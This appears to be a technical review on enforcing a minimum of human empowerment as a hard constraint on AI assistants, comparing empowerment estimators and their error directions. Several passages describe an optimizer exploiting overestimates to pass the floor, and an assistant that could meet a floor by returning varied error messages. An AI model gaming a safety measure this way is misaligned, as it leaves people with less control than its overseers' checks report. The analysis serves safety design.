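# Learned estimates of human empowerment as hard constraints on AI assistants

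## What an empowerment floor is and why it rests on an estimate

An empowerment floor is a limit that forbids an AI assistant from leaving the person it helps with less than a set amount of control over what happens next. Within that limit, the assistant tries to be helpful in the ordinary sense, such as by finishing tasks quickly and well. Its designers measure the person's control with empowerment, a quantity from information theory, and write the minimum as τ. Nobody can calculate empowerment exactly outside very small worlds, so a learned model, the estimator, supplies the estimate that the designers compare with τ. Most of the theory of such limits comes from safe reinforcement learning, where the limited quantity is usually a physical hazard and rarely anything about a person.

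### Empowerment and effective empowerment

The measure dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined it as the capacity of an agent's "actuation channel". The idea is to treat the world as a communication line: actions go in at one end and later states come out at the other. The mutual information I(A; S′) between action and later state is the average amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. Empowerment in a state s is the largest value this can take over all ways of choosing the actions:

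E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, that in a world without chance the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. A person with four buttons that lead to four different states has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the buttons are rewired so that they lead to only two states, the person has 1 bit, even though there are still four buttons.

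Effective empowerment is the same mutual information, computed for the way the person actually behaves instead of maximised over possible strategies. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses it because a learner has samples of what people do, but none of what they would do under a more powerful strategy. The two values can differ widely. If the person with four working buttons presses the first one 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, effective empowerment is about 0.24 bits, while empowerment is still 2 bits. Effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment, because actual behaviour is one of the strategies included in the maximum. A given floor is therefore stricter when applied to effective empowerment, and someone with settled habits may fall below it whatever the assistant does.

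That ordering needs some care over several steps, because people react to events as well as cause them. If someone looks up whenever a lamp comes on, their actions carry information about the lamp without influencing it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) therefore uses directed information, which counts only the information that flows from actions to later states, and proves the ordering for that measure.

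### A floor instead of a maximum

Early work on assistance made empowerment part of the objective. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added it to the assistant's reward with a fixed weight, so the assistant received more reward for leaving the person more control. This helped simulated people trapped by heavy blocks in a grid, without the assistant having to guess where they wanted to go.

When optimized strongly, though, the same objective rewards control that nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. Under one robot policy, the moves toward the goals work and a board of seven on/off toggles is frozen. The person can attain any goal, and empowerment is log₂ 13, about 3.70 bits. Under the other policy, the toggles work but the person can't reach any of the goals. Each step now offers eight distinguishable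 choices, flipping one of the seven toggles or leaving them all alone, so empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. An empowerment maximizer therefore selects the second policy. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the more everyday example of a couple who lose many holiday options when they have a child. No one wants an assistant that steers them away from parenthood for that reason.

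A floor requires less. With τ at 3 bits, both of the robot's policies are permissible, and the robot uses the helpfulness objective to choose the one that gets the person what they want. The level still matters a good deal, because at τ = 4 bits the floor would forbid the useful policy and allow the board of toggles.

### The floor as a constrained decision problem

The standard way to write this down is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem in which an agent maximizes expected reward subject to limits on other expected quantities. With R(π) for the expected reward of the assistant's policy π and E(π) for the empowerment it leaves the person, averaged over the states that come up:

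maximize R(π) subject to E(π) ≥ τ

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses constraints in this "at least" form. Most of the safety literature uses an "at most" form instead. The basic problem in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), for example, keeps an expected cost at or below a limit. An empowerment floor fits that form if the cost is the shortfall from the most empowerment the person could have. If that maximum is 2 bits and τ is 1.2 bits, then "empowerment at least 1.2 bits" becomes "shortfall at most 0.8 bits".

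Treating the floor as a limit on shortfall flips the sign of estimation errors along with the inequality, so overestimating empowerment means underestimating the shortfall. Suppose the true empowerment is 1.0 bit and the estimator returns 1.3. The estimated shortfall is 0.7, which is within the limit, but the true shortfall is 1.0, which exceeds it. When a safety paper warns about underestimating cost, the equivalent error for a floor is therefore overestimating empowerment. This optimistic error can let a violation through.

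The usual method of solution attaches a price to the constraint. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) + λ (E(π) − τ)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or more. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and moving λ according to whether the floor holds:

new λ = max(0, λ − η (E(π) − τ))

with η a step size. Take an assistant that handles travel and has two possible behaviours. If it books everything itself it earns a reward of 10 and leaves the person 0.8 bits. If it offers options and waits it earns 9.4 and leaves 1.8 bits. Let τ = 1.2, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.5. Booking everything scores 10 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 9.8 and offering options scores 9.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 9.7, so the assistant books everything. That is 0.4 bits under the floor, and λ rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. At the new price the scores are 9.72 and 9.82, and the assistant switches to offering options.

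The assistant now exceeds the floor, so λ falls again. With small enough steps, it settles around 0.6, where the two behaviours score equally, because switching from one to the other lowers reward by 0.6 and adds exactly one bit of empowerment. A multiplier above zero at the solution means the constraint is active, so the assistant meets the floor exactly and would earn more reward if the floor were lower.

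Du and colleagues used a fixed weight on empowerment, so their designer chooses the weight and finds out afterwards how much empowerment results. With a floor, the designer chooses the minimum amount of empowerment, and training finds the weight needed to reach it. Paternain and colleagues prove that, for ordinary CMDPs, searching over weights in this way gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy strictly exceeds the floor.

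### Three meanings of "hard"

At λ = 0.6, neither of the travel assistant's behaviours meets the floor exactly. The best solution mixes them, booking everything in 60% of episodes and offering options in 40%, which averages exactly 1.2 bits. Whether this mixture respects a hard floor depends on which of three meanings of "hard" is intended.

Under the weakest reading, empowerment must meet the floor only on average across episodes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that such a constraint lets some runs exceed the cost limit if others stay far enough below it. A stricter reading requires empowerment to meet the floor throughout an episode with high probability, say in 95% of episodes. The strictest reading requires it to meet the floor in every state the person passes through. If empowerment stays constant within each episode, the three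 readings give the following results.

| Meaning of "hard" | Episodes below the floor | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| On average over episodes | 60% | 9.76 |
| With probability at least 95% | 5% | 9.43 |
| In every state | none | 9.40 |

The order of the rewards is typical. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter formulations usually give more safety and less reward. They also report that the popular open-source libraries mostly constrain a total over the episode. Even if such a constraint is certain to hold, high values at some steps can offset low values at others. A designer who wants a floor of "never below τ" but uses a standard library is therefore likely to get a weaker guarantee. Many of these algorithms also reach the required level only once training has converged, so they don't guarantee it for people present during training.

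Limiting the expected number of steps below the floor also limits the probability that an episode contains any such step, because that probability cannot exceed the expected number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns humanoid and aerial robots, builds this limit into a per-step penalty. For an episode of 100 steps and a tolerated risk of 5%, each unsafe step adds 0.9995 to the total penalty and each safe step subtracts 0.0005. Keeping the expected total at or below zero then keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below 0.05. The guarantee is exact without discounting but weakens slightly when the algorithm gives later steps less weight. The constraint can also be far stricter than necessary. If only 2% of episodes contain unsafe steps but each of those has 50, the expected number is 1, so the policy fails the constraint even though its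 risk is below 5%.

### A constraint that moves with the assistant

All of this treats the empowerment of a behaviour as a given number, like the cost of a robot's collision. Standard CMDP theory attaches a fixed cost to each state and action. A policy's total cost is then the sum of those costs, weighted by how often the policy visits each state-action pair. The proof by Paternain and colleagues depends on this weighted sum, because averaging two policies' visiting frequencies then also averages their total costs.

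Empowerment is different because the assistant is part of the channel. What a person's button press leads to depends on what the assistant does next. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines effective empowerment as a function of the state and the assistant's whole policy. In the paper's simulated grids, an assistant trained to empower one user reduced a bystander's effective empowerment in 27% to 96% of environments, depending on the condition. The rate changed sharply with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same. These results are about bystanders, but the empowerment of the person the assistant serves depends on the assistant's policy in the same way. This dependence remains even after taking the maximum over the person's behaviour. In the toggle example, the 9 bits and the 3.70 bits are for the same state under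 two robot policies.

A small case shows how much trouble this makes. Two buttons control a lamp. One assistant policy leaves the wiring straight and another reverses it, and under either one the person has 1 bit of control. A third policy tosses a fair coin after every press to decide which wiring applies. Its visiting frequencies are the exact average of the other two, and the person has no control at all. Two policies that clear a floor can thus have an average that fails it, which in the standard theory cannot happen. (The travel assistant's 60/40 mixture keeps its average of 1.2 bits only if the assistant picks one behaviour for the whole episode and the person can tell which.)

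So the proof that replacing the constraint with a weighted penalty loses nothing does not carry over, and the Lagrangian method becomes a sensible heuristic. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes how to handle constraints that are nonlinear in visiting frequencies. Dynamic programming no longer applies, but an algorithm can take the derivative of the constrained quantity at the current policy, use it as a temporary per-step reward, make a small policy update, and then recompute the derivative. For an empowerment floor, this means that values learned under an earlier version of the assistant may be wrong for the current one, even in states that look identical.

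### Why designers have to estimate

Calculating empowerment exactly requires the probability of every outcome for every sequence of actions. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm then finds the channel capacity by adjusting the action probabilities until the mutual information between actions and outcomes stops growing. In Salge and colleagues' example of a maze, the agent has five actions, so there are 5ⁿ possible sequences over n steps. That is 3,125 sequences for five steps, nearly ten million for ten, and about 95 trillion for twenty. Conversations and software projects allow far more than five actions at each step.

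Du and colleagues ran into this problem as soon as they wanted to involve real people, so they replaced empowerment with the spread of end states across simulated runs. With this substitute, success in the grid where the person is trapped in a corner fell from 100% to 99%, because the inaccurate measure occasionally led the assistant to block the goal. That loss is small when the measure is only a bonus in the reward, but a floor with the same inaccuracy would sometimes be met even though the person was blocked.

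More computing power would not remove the need for an estimate, because the inputs are themselves guesses. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent's figure for its own empowerment is only as good as its model of the world, and effective empowerment needs a model of the person too. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses a pre-trained language model in place of the person, and the resulting figure is an upper bound. A floor also requires a more accurate estimate than maximization does. The learned estimate in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* may be off by an additive constant, which does not affect which behaviour scores highest but can change whether a score clears τ.

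An estimator's error is the difference between its estimate and the true empowerment. An estimator that returns exactly 9 bits for the board of useless toggles has made no error, and whether empowerment is the right thing to protect is a separate question. In the travel assistant example, suppose the estimator assigns 1.3 bits to booking everything when the true value is 0.8. The floor then appears to be met with 0.1 bits to spare, so the multiplier falls to zero and the assistant books everything in every episode.

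## Choosing an estimator and knowing which way it errs

The travel assistant fell below its empowerment floor because the estimator returned a figure 0.5 bits too high. Suppose the estimates had instead been 0.5 bits too low, at 0.3 bits for booking everything and 1.3 for offering options. The assistant would then book everything in 10% of episodes instead of the correct 60%, and earn 9.46 instead of 9.76. The person would keep 1.7 bits on average, above the floor of 1.2. Because an underestimate only makes the assistant somewhat less helpful, while an overestimate of the same size violates the constraint, a designer needs to know which way an estimator errs before asking how accurate it is.

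### Guessing the action from its outcome

One family of estimators trains a model, the decoder, to guess what the person did from the state that followed. If the decoder guesses well, the action must have left a trace in the outcome, and mutual information measures the size of that trace. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to estimate empowerment from images, where listing every state is impossible. It starts from an identity:

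I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

H(A | s) is the entropy of the actions, which measures how uncertain an observer is about the action before seeing its result. H(A | S′, s) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the result. If a person presses each of four working buttons equally often and the result shows which one was pressed, the entropy is 2 bits, the remaining uncertainty is 0 bits, and the mutual information is 2 bits.

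Computing the remaining uncertainty requires p(a | s′, s), the true probability of each action given the outcome, which nobody knows. The variational bound puts the decoder's probability q in its place:

V = H(A | s) + E[log q(A | S′, s)]

V is the action entropy plus the average log-probability that the decoder gives the true action. Subtracting V from the true mutual information cancels the entropy and leaves

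I − V = E[log p(A | S′, s) − log q(A | S′, s)] = E[KL(p(· | S′, s) ‖ q(· | S′, s))]

The KL divergence on the right measures how far the decoder's probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, so V cannot exceed I, and V equals I only when the decoder's probabilities match the true ones. If the decoder always gives the true button a probability of 0.9, for instance, V is 2 + log₂ 0.9 ≈ 1.85 bits instead of 2. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, give the same expression for the gap and note that V is also a lower bound on empowerment, since a poorly chosen action distribution can only lower I.

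The method needs a decoder, which learns from records of starting states, actions and outcomes, and an action distribution, which the designer can fix or train. It does not need a model of the world, because samples of what happened are enough to compute the average.

The inequality holds for a decoder that the designer fixes before collecting the test data, but it can fail badly on the data used to train the decoder. Suppose the four buttons are disconnected, but every saved screen shows the time. A large network can memorize which button was pressed at which time, so on its training data it gives the true button a probability near 1. The formula then yields 2 + 0 = 2 bits, although the person has no control. On new presses, the same decoder does no better than chance. If it puts 97% on one button and 1% on each of the others, its score averages about −3 bits. This is a poor estimate of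 the true value, zero, but because it is too low, it would not lead the designer to conclude that a required minimum had been met when it had not.

Published methods depart from the plain formula in ways that can lose this protection. Mohamed and Rezende weight the action entropy by a factor 1/β to keep the optimization stable. If the factor is 1.5, four disconnected buttons score 1.5 × 2 − 2 = 1 bit instead of 0. To save computation, they also fit another network to the result by least squares and use its output as the estimate, which can err in either direction. Karl and colleagues draw outcomes from a simulator, which they learn from data when the real dynamics are unknown. Their bound is therefore below the empowerment a person would have in the simulator, but it can exceed the person's actual empowerment if the simulated buttons work more reliably than the real ones.

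A more basic problem is the entropy term. When the designer draws the actions from a known distribution, H(A | s) is simply a number. When a person chooses the actions, the designer has to estimate it, usually with a model r(a | s) that predicts the person's behaviour. Replacing H(A | s) with −E[log r(A | s)] changes the error to

estimate − I = KL(p(· | s) ‖ r(· | s)) − E[KL(p(· | S′, s) ‖ q(· | S′, s))]

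A bad decoder still lowers the estimate, but a bad model of the person raises it. For example, a person who presses the first of four working buttons 97% of the time has 0.24 bits of effective empowerment. If r, the model of the person, assigns equal probability to all four buttons and the decoder is perfect, the estimate is 2 bits.

### Matching actions to outcomes

When actions are free text, a decoder has to spread probability over every message the person might have written. A contrastive estimator faces an easier task. It receives an action and K outcomes, only one of which followed from that action, and learns a score f that should be highest for the true pair. The usual objective, InfoNCE, is

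C = E[log(e^f(a, s′) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(a, s′ⱼ)))]

On fresh data, C is on average a lower bound on the mutual information, however poor the score f is. C is also at most log K. The true outcome is one of the K terms in the sum, so the denominator is at least 1/K of the numerator, and the fraction is at most K.

With K = 256 the ceiling is 8 bits, so a person with 10 bits of empowerment scores no more than 8. If the floor is 9 bits, every policy appears to violate it. The Lagrange multiplier then keeps rising during training, so helpfulness counts for less and less. Raising K raises the ceiling, but the comparison outcomes come from the N available samples, so K can be at most N and the ceiling at most log N.

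For C to bound I(A; S′ | s), all K outcomes must start from the same state s. This is feasible in a simulator, which can return to a state hundreds of times, but not in a conversation. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gets around this by training two scores on outcomes from many different states and subtracting one from the other. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) adapts the method to text under the name EELMA. EELMA measures the effective empowerment of AI agents, not of the people using them, but a text assistant would pose much the same estimation problem.

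EELMA first turns each observation and action into a short vector with a pre-trained text model, so that two wordings of the same situation end up close together. It then trains one score on the current observation o, the action a and a later observation o*, and another score that leaves out the action. After training, the scores are approximately

f₁ = log P(o* | o, a) − log P(o*) + C₁(o, a)

f₂ = log P(o* | o) − log P(o*) + C₂(o)

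Subtracting f₂ from f₁ cancels log P(o*) and leaves log P(o* | o, a) − log P(o* | o) plus C₁ − C₂. The average of the log-probability difference is the effective empowerment.

The difference between the two scores is not a lower bound, even though both come from objectives that are. Suppose an observation and action together carry 5 bits about the future and the observation alone carries 4, so the action adds 1 bit. If the estimates are 4.9 and 3.5, both are too low, but their difference, 1.4 bits, is too high. The leftover terms add more error. Song and colleagues expect these terms to vanish at the optimum as K grows, but warn that training with a finite K can leave a bias. The objective alone does not guarantee that they vanish, whatever the value of K. Adding 2 to f₁ for every possible outcome of one action multiplies the top and bottom of the InfoNCE fraction by the same amount, so the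 training loss stays the same while the estimate for that action rises by 2 nats (2.9 bits). For the same reason, the log K ceiling does not apply to EELMA's final figure.

EELMA ranked states well in small text games, where counting transitions can give the true value. The games were three grid layouts and a four-disk Tower of Hanoi, played by language models, and the rank correlation between estimate and truth was 0.80 to 0.94. When the same positions appeared in varied natural language, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Direct counting had typical errors of 0.30 and 0.44 bits because it treats every wording as a new state.

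However, rank correlation cannot reveal a constant offset. If four behaviours leave a person with 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.8 bits of empowerment, and an estimator adds 0.5 to each, the rank correlation is still 1. But with the threshold τ at 1.2, the estimator passes the behaviour that leaves 0.9 bits, because it estimates 1.4. If the offset were the same everywhere, a designer could measure it once in a small world and subtract it. EELMA's leftover error can differ between states and actions, so a single correction may not fit them all.

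The errors are also large compared with the empowerment levels in the paper. Agents that reasoned step by step had about 0.29 bits of effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi, so an error of 0.13 bits is nearly half of that. In a web-browsing test on a copy of Reddit, Song and colleagues trained EELMA with three random seeds and obtained 0.472, 0.426 and 0.366 bits for the same agent. With a floor of 0.4 bits, the choice of seed would have decided whether that agent passed. When agents typed invalid passwords, the average estimate was −0.11 bits, although the true value cannot be negative.

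A high score can also mislead even when the estimate is correct. In retail customer-service tasks, weak models invented invalid tool calls, and each call produced a different error message. EELMA scored these models higher than stronger ones because the weak models' actions carried information about which message came back. An assistant that answered a person's failed requests with varied error messages could meet a floor on that person's estimated empowerment in the same way.

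### How much a finite sample can certify

Even a perfectly designed estimator works from a limited number of samples. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any rule that turns N samples into a number and that works for every distribution. "Works" means that the number is no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. They prove that, for N of at least 50, such a rule returns at most

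2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%, however large the true value is. For 100 samples the ceiling is 14.2 nats, or 20.5 bits. With 10,000 samples it is 33.8 bits, so a hundred times as much data raises it by only 13.3 bits.

The proof uses the fact that actions cannot carry more information than their own entropy. Suppose one person picks from a practically endless stock of messages and another from a limited stock, on the order of N² messages. In N samples, neither is likely to repeat a rare message, so their records look alike. The second person's messages have an entropy of at most 2 ln N plus a constant. A rule that does not overestimate for the second person therefore cannot return a much larger number for the first, because the records it works from are so similar.

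A lower ceiling of ln N nats applies to methods that treat mutual information as a general KL divergence between two distributions. McAllester and Stratos prove this for the case where one distribution is fully known and the other is only sampled. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) restate it for samples from both in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, and conclude that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information. For 100 samples the ceiling is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, the same as for a contrastive estimator that uses all 100 outcomes as comparisons.

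These ceilings hold for rules that must work for every distribution. If the designer knows the action distribution, the rule no longer has to allow for a person with a limited stock of messages, and a fixed decoder can certify far more. Suppose a test program picks action sequences uniformly from 2²⁰ possibilities, so that the action entropy is exactly 20 bits. The designer trains a decoder, freezes it, and mixes in 1% uniform guessing:

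q = 0.99 × (decoder's probability) + 0.01 / 2²⁰

Without the mixing, a confident wrong guess would have a log-probability of minus infinity. With it, each sample contributes between −6.6 and +19.99 bits to V, a range of width w = 26.6. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of N independent values can overshoot its expected value by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, the overshoot is no more than

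w × √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

For 100 fresh samples and 95% confidence, this margin is 3.3 bits. If the decoder identifies all 100 sequences almost perfectly, the average is 19.99 bits and the certified amount is about 16.7 bits, which is well above the ln N ceiling of 6.6 bits but still below 20.5. Each confident mistake would lower the certified amount by 0.27 bits. With longer sequences, the same number of samples can certify more than either figure, for example about 32.9 bits at 99% confidence when the sequences are 40 bits long.

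For small floors the ceilings hardly matter, and the margin becomes the main obstacle. With four buttons, an entropy of 2 bits and a decoder that is right 100 times out of 100, mixing in 1% uniform guessing gives a certified amount of only 0.93 bits, less than the travel assistant's floor of 1.2. Mixing in 15% instead lowers the average slightly but narrows the range, which raises the certified amount to 1.27 bits. The designer must choose the mixing share before seeing the test data, because choosing it afterwards would invalidate the confidence level.

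The exception does not cover a real person using an assistant normally, because they choose their own actions. The entropy of those actions is unknown, so the designer has to infer it from the same kind of samples. If there are only a few possible actions, such as four buttons, counting how often the person uses each one can give a reasonable lower bound on the entropy. Counting does not work for free text, which has too many possible actions. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating both entropies with predictive models and subtracting one from the other. This can measure large values in practice, but the result is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound.

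The exception covers a simulated person, and it could cover a volunteer who follows randomly generated instructions. Either test gives a lower bound on the empowerment that the assistant's environment allows someone able to carry out those instructions. Neither measures effective empowerment, because people do not act at random. The certificate also covers only an assistant whose behaviour the designer fixed before the test, because an optimizer that searches many behaviours for a high score will tend to find those that scored well by luck.

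### Modelling the outcomes instead

Other estimators try to describe directly what each action leads to. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, assume that outcomes depend on actions through a matrix plus Gaussian noise:

S′ = G(s) A + noise

Neural networks learn G(s), along with a way of encoding states and actions so that the assumption roughly holds. Empowerment then has an exact formula:

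E(s) = ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + pᵢσᵢ)

Here σᵢ is how strongly the i-th independent direction of action moves the outcome relative to the noise, and pᵢ is the share of a fixed effort that goes into that direction.

Zhao and colleagues offer the Gaussian model as an improvement on variational bounds, which they say are often biased, unstable in training and in need of a lot of data. But for a floor on empowerment, a downward bias is safer, and the Gaussian model can overestimate. With one direction and pσ = 15, the formula gives 2 bits. If the real noise has four times the variance that the model assumes, the true figure is ½ log₂(1 + 15/4) = 1.12 bits. Zhao and colleagues judge estimators partly by whether they lead an agent to balance a pendulum upright. That tests where the estimate peaks, so an estimator that was 1 bit too high everywhere would still pass.

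Du and colleagues used two cruder measures. In their grid world, they simulated 1,000 random trajectories from a state and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. For continuous control, where counting distinct states makes no sense, they used the variance of the end states:

spread(s) = Var(final states of random trajectories from s)

Neither estimator requires training if a simulator is available, but both can mistake chance for control. In the example of the lamp whose wiring depends on a coin toss after every press, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off, so counting end states gives 1 bit even though the person has no influence. Du and colleagues state that their variance measure assumes noise is fairly low and the same everywhere. An assistant that made the world more erratic would violate this assumption and raise the score.

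Variance is also not in bits, so it can't be compared with τ without a conversion, and no single conversion works. If the only end points are −10 and +10, equally likely, the variance is 100 and the person has at most 1 bit. If there are 21 evenly spaced, equally likely end points from −10 to +10, the variance is about 37 and the person can have up to 4.4 bits. Requiring a variance of at least 50 would rule out the situation with 21 end points and allow the one with two.

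The measure worked well enough as a bonus in the reward. In a study in which 20 people landed a simulated spacecraft with a copilot, the average success rate was 33% with the variance bonus and 17% without it. The bonus used 10 random trajectories per state and had a weight of 0.001. When Du and colleagues increased the weight too far, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. The measure depends on where the craft could end up under random control, so it can be high even when the pilot has little influence.

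A reachable-option model makes a more direct prediction. For each candidate future state g, it estimates whether the person could bring g about from the current state. The simplest version counts the states that pass:

Ê(s) = log₂(number of states g that the model predicts the person can reach)

A designer can also weight the states, for example by how reliably the person can reach them or how much they are likely to matter. The model has to learn what the person can do with the assistant present, not just what could happen in the world. Missing an option lowers the count, while including an option the person doesn't have raises it and overstates the person's empowerment.

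Du and colleagues describe a scene that shows how an estimator can overestimate empowerment. A robot can open four doors for a person, but one is too small to walk through and two lead to the same place. A model that counts open doors gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The person can reach only two different places, so their actual empowerment is 1 bit.

False positives matter more as the list of candidate states grows. Suppose a model classifies 10,000 states, of which the person can reach 16, so the true figure is 4 bits. If the model labels all 16 correctly but also labels only 1% of the rest as reachable, it counts about 116 states and estimates 6.9 bits. The person would then wrongly pass a floor of 6 bits. A planner that searches the model for ways to increase the count will find even more false options.

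### Stopping where the person becomes unpredictable

Instead of estimating everything the person could do, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* asks how predictable their next words are. Its method, Empower, trains a coding assistant to write the obvious parts of a program and stop before the choices begin. It takes an existing program, cuts it at a random point, and looks at the text that follows. A pre-trained language model gives each possible continuation of length i a probability π̂, and the rule selects the longest one for which

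−log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η

The condition is equivalent to requiring the probability of the whole continuation to exceed 2^−η. Suppose the next four tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model handles one at a time, have probabilities 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. The running product is 0.98, then 0.93, 0.84 and 0.25. With η = 0.32 the limit is 0.80, so the rule stops after three tokens. With η = 4 the limit is 0.06, so it continues past the fourth. The assistant then trains on the selected continuations, so in use it stops where it has learned to stop and does not check the rule.

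The entropy of the person's next token is an upper limit on empowerment, because the token cannot carry more information than that into the future text. Empower estimates this entropy from a single observed token, as −log₂ π̂. If the language model predicts the person imperfectly, the estimate is on average too high. The score is therefore an approximate upper bound on effective empowerment, and it would sometimes pass a floor when effective empowerment is below it. For example, a person typing random letters would score high even if the letters had no effect on how the program runs.

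Empower applies the score to the text that the assistant takes over. An upper bound is useful there because, if it is low, the person gives up little by not writing that text. A single token's score is weak evidence of this, though, because it can be well below the entropy of the choice. If the usual choice has a probability of 97% and three alternatives have 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits, but the score is 0.04 bits when someone makes the usual choice. The training programs also came from a language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, rather than people, so the method was not trained on what human programmers find obvious.

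The user study compared Empower with an untrained version of the same assistant that could suggest at most 20 tokens. Eighteen people worked on programming problems with both, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would rather use Empower (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, against 6.2% of the other assistant's, and deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 against 12.9). Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were roughly half as long. Although 61% of participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant, that result was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

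This is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops early, but it is not evidence about a floor on empowerment, because the study did not measure how much control participants had. The study used η = 4 because people in a pilot tended to prefer it, and that value has no established link to a particular number of bits of empowerment left to the person.

The table compares the estimators as tools for enforcing a floor. "Certifiable" means a designer can show, with a stated level of confidence, that the true value is at least that high.

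| Estimator | Direction of error | Largest certifiable floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed decoder, fresh data, known action distribution | Too low on average; too high only by sampling luck | Action entropy minus the sampling margin (16.7 bits in the 20-bit example) |
| Decoder scored on its training data | Can be far too high | None |
| Fixed decoder, fresh data, person's entropy unknown | Either way; too high if the model of the person is poor | At most 2 ln N + 5 nats without further assumptions (20.5 bits for 100 samples) |
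| InfoNCE, fixed score, fresh data, comparisons from the same state | Too low on average | Below log₂ K (8 bits for K = 256) |
| EELMA's difference of two scores | Either way | None |
| Gaussian channel model | Either way; too high if the real noise is greater than assumed | None, unless the model's assumptions are known to hold |
| Variance of end states | Either way; rises with noise | None, because it is not in bits |
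| Reachable-option count | Too high with false positives, too low with missed options | None without a limit on the number of false positives |
| Empower's likelihood score | Too high on average | None, because it approximates an upper bound |

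## How optimization turns estimator noise into violations of the floor

An optimizer considers many possible behaviours and tends to return one whose empowerment the estimator has overstated. An estimator can therefore be unsafe to use with a floor even if its errors average zero.

### One hundred unsafe plans

Suppose the floor is 3 bits of empowerment and an assistant is choosing a plan. The unsafe plans leave the person with 2.5 bits, and each is more helpful than any safe plan. Each plan's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25 bits. An unsafe plan passes the check only if its estimate is too high by at least 0.5 bits, or two standard deviations, which happens with probability 2.3%.

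A designer who tested this estimator on randomly chosen unsafe plans would find that it rejects 97.7% of them. But the optimizer can search every unsafe plan, and if there are 100, the probability that the estimator rejects them all is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. There is therefore about a 90% chance that at least one passes, in which case the optimizer chooses an unsafe plan because it is more helpful than every safe one. This 90% is the selected risk, the probability that the optimizer's chosen plan violates the true constraint.

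The returned plan's estimate also looks acceptable. Unsafe plans that pass have an average estimate of about 3.09 bits, which is 0.59 bits too high, even though the estimator's average error over all plans is zero.

| Unsafe plans searched | Selected risk, standard deviation 0.25 | Selected risk, standard deviation 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 21% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.3% |
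| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96% |

Halving the noise helps a lot, but searching more plans can cancel the benefit. The calculation also depends on the errors being independent. If all 100 plans shared a single error, they would pass or fail together and the selected risk would stay at 2.3%. Real estimators fall between these two cases, because similar plans tend to get similar errors.

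### Why errors matter differently in a constraint

An estimator can rank behaviours correctly and still put one of them on the wrong side of a floor. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about learned costs, which training compares with a fixed threshold.

A small error also has different consequences when the estimate is a constraint rather than the objective. Suppose every estimate is within 0.1 bits of the truth. An optimizer that maximizes the estimate loses at most 0.2 bits, since the best option can look 0.1 worse than it is and the chosen one 0.1 better. Now suppose the assistant instead maximizes reward and must keep the estimate above a floor of 3 bits. One plan leaves the person 3.05 bits and earns a reward of 10, and the next best plan earns 6. If the estimate for the first plan is 2.95, the assistant has to reject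 it and loses 4 units of reward. If the true value is 2.95 and the estimate is 3.05, the assistant chooses the plan and violates the floor, because a hard floor doesn't allow even a 0.05-bit shortfall.

The same errors don't change whether a plan passes when it is far from the threshold. A plan that leaves the human 5 bits of empowerment passes whether the estimate is 4.9 or 5.1. An estimator's average accuracy over all plans is therefore a poor guide to how well it will enforce a floor.

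### Whether the floor is active

If the unsafe plans in the example were less helpful than the safe ones, the optimizer would return a safe plan, even though two or three unsafe plans would still pass by mistake. The optimizer therefore exploits estimator errors only when the constraint is active, meaning that the assistant could get more reward if the floor were lower.

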